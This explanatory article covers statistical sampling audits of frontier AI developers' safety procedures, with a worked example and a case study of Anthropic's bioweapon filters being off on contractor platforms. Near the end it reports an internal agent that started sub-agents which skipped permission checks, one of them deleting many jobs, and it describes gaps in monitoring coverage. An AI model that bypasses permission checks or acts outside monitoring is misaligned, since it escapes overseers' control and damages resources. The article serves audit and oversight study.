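# Sampling-based audits of AI developers' safety control procedures and how their results are reported

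## What an audit of safety control procedures tests

Companies that build the most capable AI models, or frontier developers, publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, in which they promise to limit certain dangers: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model itself. Twelve companies had one in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Each company turns its promises into procedures, such as tests before release, sign-offs, filters and reviews of who has access to what. Whether staff follow these procedures is a factual question, but few people can answer it. Customers and governments cannot see inside the company, and Homewood and colleagues point out that board members and employees with limited visibility may not know either.

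An audit of safety control procedures tests whether staff carried out a procedure on the occasions when it was due. The auditor is independent of the people who do the work. There are often too many occasions to check them all, so the auditor checks a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest.

An audit of safety control procedures checks whether an employee or a piece of software did what the procedure required on a particular occasion. A model test measures the model's output on questions or tasks, such as whether it can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol or whether a determined user can get round its refusals. The results can easily differ. A model may prove alarmingly capable while the procedure passes in full, because staff ran the test, reported the result and escalated it as the rules required. A developer may also skip half the steps before releasing a model that turns out to be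 harmless.

Outside checks of frontier developers have so far been mostly model tests and security certificates. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes outsiders re-running a developer's evaluations or attacking its safeguards with their own methods. It excludes regulatory compliance assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes a fuller regime, uses "auditing" to cover both verifying a developer's safety claims and judging its systems and practices, including how it makes safety decisions, on the basis of non-public information.

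Little has been published about audits of AI developers' procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that independent checks extend to organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Most knowledge about sampling such procedures therefore comes from accounting, medicine and the regulation of online platforms, where auditors face the same problem and have published results.

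### From a promise to an instance

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out its safety framework in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy makes a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. An auditor can't check this promise directly and has to work down from it to something that did or didn't happen on a particular day. In the table below, the promise is Anthropic's and the lower links are illustrative.

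| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Promise | The officer approves deployment decisions on the basis of risk assessments |
| Objective | No model reaches users before an accountable person has weighed its risks |
| Control | A release gate: a new model stays closed to users until an approval is on file |
| Control steps | The risk team delivers a written assessment; the officer reads it and signs; an engineer confirms the signature before opening the model to users |
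| Instances | The officer's signature for the release of 4 March, for the release of 19 April, and so on |

The objective is the outcome that must hold for the developer to keep its promise. A control is a measure the developer has set up to prevent or detect a particular failure, and a control step is one checkable action within it. An instance is one occasion when a step was due. The population is all the instances in the period the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about.

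Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. The five controls are two designated monitors, an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, a triage system for user feedback, a quarterly review of threat models and a check-in meeting after each release. Their grading sheet has a yes-or-no box for each control. This works for the monitors, since the company either has named two people or has not, but it works poorly for the meetings. If a company made twenty releases and held seventeen meetings, the auditor would need to record a count, because neither "yes" nor "no" would be a fair answer.

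Some promises are worded too loosely for an auditor to test whether they were kept. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check from the publication dates. But it says only that the company will "usually" seek feedback on the draft from trusted outside parties. An auditor can count how often that happened, but no single omission breaks the promise. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers replace optional clauses with if-then commitments, which specify when a step is required.

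### Design, operation and effect

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, separates a control's design from its operation. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of controls over financial reporting, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. The question of operation is whether they do operate it that way. The public mostly cares about the control's effect, which is whether it made the harm less likely.

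In the release gate example, the officer might sign for every release on time but see only a two-page summary from which the risk team leaves out failed tests. The control would then operate perfectly but be poorly designed. Or the officer might see everything and sign on time, but the tests miss an ability that users discover within a week. The company would have followed its procedure, but the procedure would have done little about the risk. Conversely, *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, notes that a missed control step does not necessarily produce an error in the accounts, because a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. A model released without a signature may likewise be harmless.

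Sampling instances mainly tests whether a procedure operates as it should. The PCAOB says the purpose of such samples is to let the auditor conclude whether controls are "being applied as prescribed". An auditor learns more about a procedure's design by following one case closely than by checking fifty quickly. In a walkthrough, auditors trace a single transaction from start to finish through the documents and systems that staff use, and ask people along the way what the procedure requires of them. The PCAOB considers walkthroughs that combine questions, observation and documents ordinarily enough to judge design. Neither a walkthrough nor a sample can establish the procedure's effect, which requires evidence about the model and its use, such as attempts to get past its filters or data on incidents.

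A sample can still expose a design fault if the auditor asks why a step failed, and the Australian standard-setter, AUASB, requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they identify. A review that Anthropic conducted itself, which was not an audit, gives a small example of a failure in operation leading to a change in design. The company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists the shortfalls it reported in October 2024 from the first year of its framework. One was that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. According to Anthropic, the delay gave its teams time for better elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The company then clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months. Anthropic also judged that its shortfalls posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, but a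 count of late evaluations can neither support nor refute that claim about their effect.

Version 3.4 makes the same distinction. It commits Anthropic to an outside review about once a year, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A control can fail occasionally and still count as effective. The PCAOB says this explicitly, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. The number of failures an auditor can accept depends on the sample size and the failure rate the auditor decided beforehand to tolerate.

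### Choosing what to test

A developer may have dozens of controls, and each may be required hundreds of times a year. The auditor must choose which controls to test and then which instances of each.

PCAOB relies on the auditor's judgement to choose which controls to test. The auditor tests those that matter to the conclusion, may skip redundant ones, and gathers more evidence where a failure is more likely or would do more damage. Homewood and colleagues describe a different method, in which the assessor tests a random set of controls for each objective, so the developer cannot guess which controls to polish. But controls are less interchangeable than instances of a single step. If an objective has five controls and the assessor draws two, each control has a three-in-five chance of going untested, and good results for a feedback system and a quarterly meeting are almost no evidence that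 a sign-off works. Random selection is therefore a poor way to decide whether to test a control on which a whole release depends. PCAOB gets some unpredictability by telling auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year.

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, allows the auditor to test all instances, pick specific ones or draw a sample. Testing all of them makes sense when there are few and each matters a lot, as with a developer that makes six major releases a year, or when software can run the check over every entry in a log. Picking suspicious cases is a good way to find problems, but the auditor cannot project the results onto the cases left out. A sample does support a conclusion about the whole population, provided every instance had a chance of being selected, ideally across the entire period.

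An audit can miss failures if the auditor samples from the wrong list. An auditor who samples from the file of signed approvals will find a signature every time, because releases that nobody approved are not in the file. The PCAOB makes the same point about unpaid bills. Sampling recorded debts will never reveal the omitted ones, so the auditor looks at later payments instead. For a release gate, the equivalent is a log of the models that went live.

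### Testing a single instance

Suppose the sample contains the officer's approval of the release of 4 March. PCAOB ranks four ways of testing such a step by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Inquiry. The auditor asks the officer and the risk team what they did. PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for the conclusion that a control works. People misremember, and Homewood and colleagues list reasons why they may also hold back, among them fear of retaliation and worry about confidentiality agreements.
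- Observation. The auditor sits in on a release meeting. The evidence covers that one meeting, people may behave differently with an auditor in the room, and for a release already in the past the method comes too late.
- Inspection. The auditor reads the records: the risk assessment, the approval, the time stamps on both.
- Re-performance. The auditor carries out the step again, independently. For an approval, that means applying the release criteria to the same assessment and seeing whether the answer is the same. For a step that consists of running a test, it means running the test.

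Auditors rely heavily on records, which take little effort to read and cover past activity. But according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US auditing organisation, checking that someone signed off a review gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. An officer who approves a ninety-page assessment after two minutes leaves the same signature as one who spent two days on it. The auditor therefore also needs to know which unusual results the reviewer queried, what they learned, and how they reached a conclusion.

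The company under audit produces the records that the auditor examines. The PCAOB considers company-produced information more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, and expects the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness or the controls that protect them. If a release manager can edit approval dates, those dates are weak evidence of when approval happened. Checking three times as many would not help, because under PCAOB standards more of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. An auditor can instead repeat the step and observe the result directly.

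Repeating a step shows what it yields when the auditor does it, but not whether anyone did it before 4 March, so the auditor still needs a dated record. Some steps in AI development are also hard to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-running an evaluation may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that the output of frontier models varies from run to run anyway. A difference between the old score and the new one may reflect careless work the first time, or only noise. This is a good reason to combine methods, and PCAOB's description of how to test operation includes all four.

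### Four outcomes

Each instance ends in one of four outcomes. The examples come from an imaginary release on 4 March.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The step was due, and the evidence shows that staff carried it out as prescribed | The officer approved the release on 3 March with the full assessment in hand |
| Deviation (accountants also say "exception") | The step was due, and staff did not carry it out as prescribed | Staff had to check the filters before launch and did so on 6 March |
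| Not applicable | The condition that makes the step due did not arise | Extra outside testing is due only for models above a capability threshold, and this model fell below it |
| Not tested | The step was due, but the auditor did not examine it or could not obtain evidence | A review of access rights was due, and the company had deleted that week's logs |

Auditing standards treat "not applicable" and "not tested" differently, although neither is a verdict on the step. Under AUASB's rules, an auditor who finds that the test does not apply to a selected item tests a replacement. An auditor who cannot test the item, by the planned method or a suitable alternative, must treat it as a deviation, and PCAOB ordinarily expects the same. The rule is strict, but without it a company could improve its results by losing records. It does not cover items the auditor did not get to. "Not tested" is the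 right label for those, because they provide no evidence about the company.

An audit also needs evidence for steps marked "not applicable", because somebody decided that the condition for the step had not arisen. Under the version of its framework in force in early February 2026, Anthropic had to write a case about the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. An auditor who marked that step "not applicable" would have relied on a judgement that the developer itself had expressed doubts about. Anthropic had meanwhile committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5,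 so the duty to write the report no longer depended on the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6.

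## A worked example: sampling an invented developer's release procedure

Suppose an AI developer released 50 models and model updates last year. Its release procedure has 12 steps, including capability tests, a written risk assessment, sign-offs by specialists in several fields and a plan for withdrawing the model. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every step was due for every release. In real procedures, some steps don't always apply, as the clinical audits discussed later illustrate. The population to sample from is therefore 12 × 50 = 600 instances of a step being due.

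Only one step failed. Before each release, the designated biosecurity specialist must sign to confirm that the filters against help with biological weapons work on the version about to go live. No one else is authorized to sign, and during some of her trips the engineers released without her signature. This happened 12 times, at scattered points in the year.

The true pass rate is 588 out of 600, or 98%, for the whole procedure, but 38 out of 50, or 76%, for the biological-safeguard sign-off. The auditor knows neither rate, can examine only about 60 instances, and has to decide which ones.

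### The chance of a clean sample

The simplest plan is to put all 600 instances in one list and draw 60 at random, a pooled sample. The first instance drawn is a pass with probability 588/600. If it is, 587 passes remain among 599 instances, and so on down to the sixtieth draw. The chance that all 60 are passes is the product of these fractions:

588/600 × 587/599 × … × 529/541 ≈ 0.279

The hypergeometric probability of zero deviations is the number of ways to choose 60 instances from the 588 passes, divided by the number of ways to choose 60 from all 600. An auditor who uses this plan therefore has a 28% chance of finding no deviations, a 38% chance of finding exactly one, and a 34% chance of finding two or more.

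When the population is large compared with the sample, removing one instance hardly changes the odds for the next. Each fraction is then close to 0.98, so the binomial approximation replaces the product with 0.98^60 ≈ 0.298. This is slightly too high, because each pass the auditor removes makes the remaining failures slightly more likely to be drawn. But the binomial form needs only a failure rate and a sample size, so the auditor can work backwards from a sample with no failures to the failure rates that could have produced it.

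### What a clean sample rules out

Call the unknown deviation rate p. The chance that n instances all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean sample unlikely, and at some value of p that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 clean instances the bound is 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

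Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, but only for samples above 30. The restriction matters for audits. With 60 clean instances the rule gives 5%, which is close to the exact value, but with five it gives 60%, when the exact formula gives 45%.

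| Clean instances | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Accountants use printed tables for the same purpose. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reprints one from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and its entry for 125 items with no deviations is also 2.4%. When a sample does contain deviations, the bound is the deviation rate at which that many or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. One deviation raises the bound from 2.4% to 3.8% in a sample of 125, and from 4.9% to 7.7% in a sample of 60.

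The formula assumes a large population, but this step was due only 50 times. In an exact calculation, a sample of five clean sign-offs is compatible with up to 21 failures among the 50 (42%), and a sample of ten with up to 11 (22%). The formula gives a higher limit in both cases, so it errs on the side of caution.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this developer's rate is below the bound, although auditors often read it that way. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed the sampling methods of seven large firms, and its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* explains a 95% confidence level as a 95% probability that the balance under test is not materially misstated. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which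 is a view of which rates were plausible before the sample was drawn.

The choice of prior matters most when the sample is small. Suppose the auditor tests five sign-offs and all pass. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate is now 1/7, or 14%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice meant to assume no prior knowledge, gives 8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this conflict between "neutral" priors as one argument for using whatever real information exists, such as last year's audit. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead people who use them in later calculations. Someone who took the 45% bound as a forecast would expect about 22 missed sign-offs next year, even though the audit found none.

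### How many instances auditors usually test

To plan a sample, the auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, p, and solves the same formula for the smallest clean sample whose upper bound does not exceed p. That sample size is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. A tolerable rate of 10% requires 29 instances, 5% requires 59, and 1% requires 299.

The standards leave the tolerable rate to the auditor. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on sampling, gives no figure. As examples, the PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when the auditor relies less on the control or has other tests of it. In its illustration, 60 items with no deviations support a tolerable rate of 5%, but two or more deviations do not. The illustration doesn't cover a single deviation, but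 by the calculation above, one in 60 is already too many to support a 5% rate at 95% confidence.

Actual sample sizes depend on how much confidence the auditor requires. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, sets 45 clean items for a 5% tolerable rate at 90% confidence in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2024). Its auditors generally use 90% confidence for control tests because they also learn about the controls in other ways. For tests of legal compliance where the controls look weak, the manual sets 95% confidence and a minimum of 58 items. (This falls just short of 95%, because a control that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass a 58-item test in 5.1% of audits.) *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of six large accounting firms. It uses the firms' planning figures to calculate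 control samples ranging from 22 items, for a 10% tolerable rate at 90% confidence, to 59, for 5% at 95%. The firms consistently planned for no deviations.

Auditors fairly commonly use a sample of 25. Two of the firms that the FRC reviewed let their teams plan for one deviation in a control that operates many times a day, which raises the sample from 25 items to 40. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it tests at least 25 items when it checks revenue, though that is a test of amounts and not of a control. If 25 instances show no deviations, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 11.3% at 95% confidence and 8.8% at 90%, so the result supports a tolerable rate of 10% at 90% confidence but not at 95%. A control that fails one time in ten would pass such a test in 7% of audits, so "25 tested, no exceptions" does not show that a control practically never fails.

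Auditors test even fewer items when a control operates less often. The FRC found that minimum samples for a weekly control ranged from 4 to 11 items. The invented developer releases about once a week, so an auditor who followed this custom would check 4 to 11 of the 50 biological-safeguard sign-offs. If a step fails a quarter of the time, the auditor has a 32% chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 4 and a 3% chance in a sample of 11.

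These customs come from financial audits, where auditors also test the accounts themselves. The developer's auditor may have no similar second test to rely on. A 5% tolerable rate would allow the sign-off to fail for two of 50 releases. If that is too many, a partial sample isn't enough, but 50 sign-offs are few enough for the auditor to read them all.

Auditors must also decide beforehand what to do if they find a deviation. Two firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that their teams may double the sample and still rely on the control if no further deviation appears. The GAO tells its auditors to consult a sampling specialist rather than evaluate an enlarged sample with the ordinary tables, because enlarging the sample gives the control a second chance to pass. If a control fails exactly 5% of the time, a sample of 45 will show no deviations in 9.9% of audits. If auditors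 who find one deviation test another 45 items and accept the control when those show none, it passes in 12.3% of audits.

### One pool or twelve strata

So far the auditor has drawn from one list of 600 instances. The auditor could instead take a stratified sample, drawing separately from each of the 12 steps. Five instances per step would also make a sample of 60.

The auditor can then find the failure only among the five sampled sign-offs. The chance that all five pass is 38/50 × 37/49 × 36/48 × 35/47 × 34/46, or 24%. Sampling ten instances per step lowers that chance to 5% but requires testing 120 instances.

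| Design | Instances tested | Chance of missing the failure | Upper bound if all pass (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled random sample | 60 | 28% | 4.9% for the procedure as a whole |
| Five per step | 60 | 24% | 45% for each step |
| Pooled random sample | 120 | 7% | 2.5% for the procedure as a whole |
| Ten per step | 120 | 5% | 26% for each step |

Stratifying lowers the chance of finding nothing by only four percentage points at 60 instances and two at 120. The improvement is small because a pooled sample of 60 already includes five biological-safeguard sign-offs on average, and stratifying only guarantees that number.

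If a pooled sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that less than 5% of all instances failed. This is true for the invented developer, whose overall failure rate is 2%. But the auditor, despite following the standard illustration exactly, has missed that a quarter of the releases went out without a check on biological weapons. The 5% bound applies to all 600 instances together. Five per cent of 600 is 30, and that many failures could all occur in one step.

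The stratified auditor with 60 passes has to report that any single step might have failed up to 45% of the time, because each step was checked only five times. Stratifying does not weaken the bound on the overall rate, since equal samples from steps of equal size still support the 4.9% figure. The pooled formula assumes that failures are spread evenly over the steps, which is when a clean sample is most likely. Any concentration of failures makes a clean stratified sample less likely, so the bound is conservative.

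Twelve separate bounds, each at 95% confidence, do not give 95% confidence in all 12 at once. An auditor who wants that joint confidence can divide the 5% risk among the steps, but five clean instances per step then show only that each step failed in at most 67% of its instances. Lower bounds require larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that a given step failed in no more than 5% of its 50 instances, the auditor needs 31 clean ones, or 372 across all 12 steps, which is well over half the population. A 10% limit requires 19 per step, or 228 in total.

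Financial auditors already test each control separately. In the GAO's worksheet, each control has its own definition of a deviation, sample size and acceptable number of deviations. The customary sample of 25, 45 or 60 items is for a single control, so an auditor who spreads 60 items over a 12-step procedure uses the same number but doesn't follow the method.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to treat controls that work only in combination as a single procedure and to evaluate deviations on that basis. If a safe release depends on all 12 steps, the natural unit to count is the release, and the invented developer's deviation rate is 12 in 50 releases, or 24%.

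The pooled design can still succeed if the sample contains a single deviation and the auditor follows it up. Even if one missing sign-off in 60 instances looks harmless, at a pass rate of 98.3%, the auditor has to investigate its cause. When deviations share a feature, such as a location, a product line or a period, *ISA (UK) 530* lets the auditor test every item with that feature. For the missing sign-off, that would mean reading the other 49. The FRC allows the auditor to treat a deviation as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances" and requires a high degree of certainty, based on additional work, that the rest of the population is unaffected. The pooled design therefore depends on this follow-up, and in 28% of audits the sample contains no deviation to follow up.

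### Sixty instances from five releases

The records for a release probably sit in one folder, so it would be convenient to pick five releases and check all 12 steps in each, which again makes 60 instances. The GAO allows something similar, with one sample of documents used to test several controls.

Instances from the same release may resemble each other. Staff may have skipped several steps in a rushed launch but none in one run by a careful manager. The correlation ρ measures this resemblance. When ρ is 0, knowing that one step failed does not help predict whether other steps in that release failed. When it is 1, all 12 pass or fail together.

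Let σ² be the variance of a single instance and ρ the correlation between any two instances from the same release. The total for m instances from one release has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the first term is the sum of their variances and the second is the sum of their covariances. This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for m independent instances, a factor survey statisticians call the design effect. With 12 steps per release and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the 60 instances give as much information about the overall rate as 60/3.2, or about 19, independent ones. If all 60 pass, the upper bound is roughly 15%, compared with 5% if they were independent.

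Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 12 of the developer's failures occurred in a single release for which nobody carried out any of the procedure. An auditor who opens five of the 50 release folders has a 90% chance of missing that release. An auditor who draws 60 instances from the full list has only a 28% chance of missing it, because the chance of drawing at least one failure does not depend on how the failures are spread across releases.

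This problem does not affect the invented developer, because its failures never occur twice in one release. Five whole releases include five biological-safeguard sign-offs, so the chance of missing the failures is 24%, the same as when testing five instances of each step. The developer's failures cluster by step instead, with a correlation of 0.21 between two instances of the same step. An auditor who saved effort by choosing three of the 12 steps at random and testing 20 instances of each would still test 60 instances, but would have a 75% chance of never looking at the sign-off.

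The auditor cannot estimate the correlation from a sample with no failures. They have to assume a value, take one from earlier audits, or avoid needing one by drawing a new sample of releases for each step.

### Giving risky instances a larger chance

The auditor can sample some steps more heavily than others. A walkthrough of the release procedure would show that the biological-safeguard sign-off depends on one person who travels. An auditor who noticed this could use half the sample on that step, checking 30 of the 50 sign-offs and 30 of the other 550 instances. The chance of missing the failure would then drop to about one in a million.

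The raw result then needs correcting. The 30 sampled sign-offs will contain about seven failures, so 53 of the 60 sampled instances pass. That is 88%, far below the true 98%, because the auditor sampled the weakest step most heavily. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each sampled instance by the number of instances it represents, which is 50/30 = 1.67 for a sign-off and 550/30 = 18.3 for any other instance. The seven failures then represent 11.7 failures out of 600, or 1.9%, which gives an estimated pass rate of 98%.

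This works only if the auditor knows each instance's chance of selection, which the FRC treats as a feature of statistical sampling. The FRC's standard also covers the closest accounting equivalent, value-weighted selection, which gives every pound or dollar the same chance and so picks large items more often. A developer's auditor might weight releases by number of users or by how capable the model is. Under the same standard, results from one stratum apply only to that stratum, so the auditor can't draw conclusions about the other 11 steps from seven failures in 30 sign-offs.

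Weighting the sample by risk leaves more uncertainty about the part of the population that the auditor thought safe. If none of the 30 instances sampled from the 550 there fails, the failure rate in that part could still be as high as 9.5%. A single failure among the 30 would count as 18, raising the estimated overall rate by three percentage points. The value of weighting also depends on how good the auditor's information is. If the auditor guesses wrong and devotes half the sample to a step that never fails, the chance of missing the biological-safeguard failure rises to 51%, compared with 28% for a simple random sample.

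### The list and the timing

Every probability so far assumes a list of all 600 instances. If the developer's release register creates an entry only when the biosecurity specialist signs, it omits unsigned releases, just as a file of signed approvals would. It then holds only 38 releases and 456 instances, all of them passes.

The GAO's worksheet has a space for the tests that showed the list to be complete. An auditor could take 15 releases from the log of models that went live and look each one up in the register. If 12 of the 50 releases in the log are missing from the register, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.7%. This small sample is enough because so many releases are missing. If only one were missing, the same test would fail to find it 70% of the time.

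The FRC found that some audit teams misunderstood why they test lists supplied by the audited company. They thought they were testing the amounts in the accounts, when the purpose is to find out whether the list is fit to use as evidence. One firm had stopped using another kind of fixed-size test, which checks whether items have a particular attribute, because its own reviewers had too many concerns about how teams applied it.

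Even with a complete list, the developer may be able to guess which releases the auditor will choose. If the auditor always takes every tenth release, beginning with the first, staff need to follow the procedure for only five releases a year. If the auditor instead picks the starting point at random from the first ten releases, staff can't be certain which ones will be tested. The PCAOB counts such systematic selection as random-based only if it has at least one random start. Always testing the final quarter also makes the sample predictable. A developer that learns the sample in advance can have missing signatures added, so the auditor should secure a copy of the logs before drawing the sample.

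Some auditors use haphazard selection, which means picking items by hand while trying to avoid any pattern. The standards permit it, but not for statistical sampling, because nobody can say what chance each item had of being selected. People who choose by hand tend to avoid awkward cases, such as a release whose files are hard to find, and those may well be the ones with missing signatures. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection, and only one of those five required a larger sample when it was used. In several audits, the FRC found that the team had entered "Random" in the sample calculator and then selected items haphazardly. A spreadsheet can produce random numbers in seconds, so there is little reason to select haphazardly instead.

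### Random choice and expert judgement

An experienced auditor may object that this case needs no probability theory. Knowing that one specialist signs and that she travels, the auditor could use her calendar to identify the 15 releases in weeks when she was away. Checking those 15 sign-offs would reveal all 12 failures. A random sample of 60 from the whole list would take four times the effort and miss every failure more than a quarter of the time.

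The objection is right about finding failures, and for a control where one failure is serious, finding one may be all that anyone needs. An auditor who has found 12 unsigned releases can conclude that the control did not work without estimating a failure rate.

It is hard for the auditor to generalise from the 15 hand-picked instances to those left unread. Twelve of the 15 failed, but nobody should report 80% as the failure rate of the sign-off, let alone of the whole procedure. If all 15 had been clean, the auditor could usefully say that the sign-off held up in the weeks when it seemed most at risk. That result would still set no upper bound on the failure rate in other weeks, when the specialist might have been ill, been overruled or forgotten. The GAO also recognises an intermediate option between hand-picked items and a statistical sample. This is the nonstatistical sample, which auditors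 may regard as representative but cannot project onto the population by calculation.

Targeted selection is also predictable, whereas a random draw of 60 from 600 gives every instance a one-in-ten chance of inspection, including those that nobody thinks are dangerous.

All seven firms in the FRC's review let their teams combine the two methods by testing the items that matter most and then sampling from the rest. To test the sign-off this way, the auditor checks all 15 releases from the weeks of travel and finds the 12 failures. The auditor then draws 20 of the other 35 releases at random, and all of them pass. This gives 95% confidence that the 35 releases outside the weeks of travel contain at most three failures. After checking 35 releases in total, the auditor can state that at least 12 of the 50 went out without a sign-off and, with 95% confidence, that no more than 15 did.

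## Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters, 2025–2026

The hypothetical developer's auditor could find the missing sign-offs because every release was on the list. Anthropic's failure was also concentrated in one place, but the company had left that place out of its risk assessment.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are classifiers, programs that read exchanges between a user and a model and block those that could help someone make such a weapon. The company first released models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.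 Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, in its second periodic risk report (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)).

A single flag, meant only for internal use, caused the gap by turning off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught. Nobody could discover the gap by reading flagged exchanges, because the platforms produced none. There was also no drop in coverage to notice, because the filters had never worked on this route.

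### How 99% coverage can hide a route with none

Suppose, for illustration, that the platforms carried 1% of Anthropic's traffic and that the filters ran on everything else. Total traffic would then be 13.3 billion exchanges, and the filters would have covered 99% of it. That would look excellent in a summary, even though 50,000 people were using the models with no filter.

An auditor's chance of missing the gap depends much more on the list than on the sample size:

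| What the auditor draws from | Exchanges tested | Chance of missing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, in one list | 60 | 55% |
| All traffic, in one list | 299 | 5% |
| Every route separately | 1 per route | 0% |
| All traffic except the platforms | Any number | 100% |

One exchange per route is enough here because the filter was off for the whole route, so any exchange would have revealed the problem. A larger sample does not help if the list of routes omits the platforms. A million clean exchanges from the other routes would put the upper bound on the deviation rate for those routes at 0.0003%, but that bound would not apply to the platforms.

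In its first periodic risk report, from February 2026 (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)), Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on the filters, which Anthropic tested by attacking them and by paying outsiders to find ways past them. Such tests show how well a filter resists attack where it is running, but a filter could pass them all while being off elsewhere. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as now writing that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

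The February report also listed manual vetting of users who were exempt from the filters. An auditor might have tested this by sampling a register of approved exemptions and checking that each person had been vetted. The contractors were exempt in practice, but nobody had decided to exempt them, so they would presumably not have been in the register. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to The Next Web, many of those vendors had no screening process that could stop even the less sophisticated threat actors Anthropic worries about.

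To find an omitted route, an auditor needs a source of data that does not depend on the control. For a filter, that source could be the systems that run the models, because every exchange uses computing time whether or not a filter checks it. Under the 1% assumption, those systems would record 13.3 billion exchanges and the filters about 13.17 billion, and the auditor would investigate the difference of 133 million. The auditor could also list every setting that turns the filters off and identify the traffic that uses it, or test each route by sending a harmless message that the filter must block.

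The lack of flags was a clue that the filters or the log were probably off. Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job is to try to make a model produce harmful content. A route on which people spend months asking dangerous questions should trigger the filters regularly.

Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents that work inside the company also omitted some traffic. Anthropic samples this traffic by risk. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a monitoring model reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. An employee whose AI use fell outside this monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one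 of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

### The later review as a sampling design

After finding the gap in the filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, read everything people had typed during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. rud.is describes the material as retained transcripts. If the company had deleted any transcripts, those belong under "not tested".

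The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms. That left 440, by the calculation in Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Red-teaming produced 378 of them. Staff read a random 30 of those 378 and all of the other 62. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful ends. An auditor would have to decide beforehand whether such a conversation counts as a deviation; in the table, it counts as a pass.

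| Group | Size | Read by staff | What the reading excludes, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, other contractors | 62 transcripts | 62 | Any misuse the readers could recognise |
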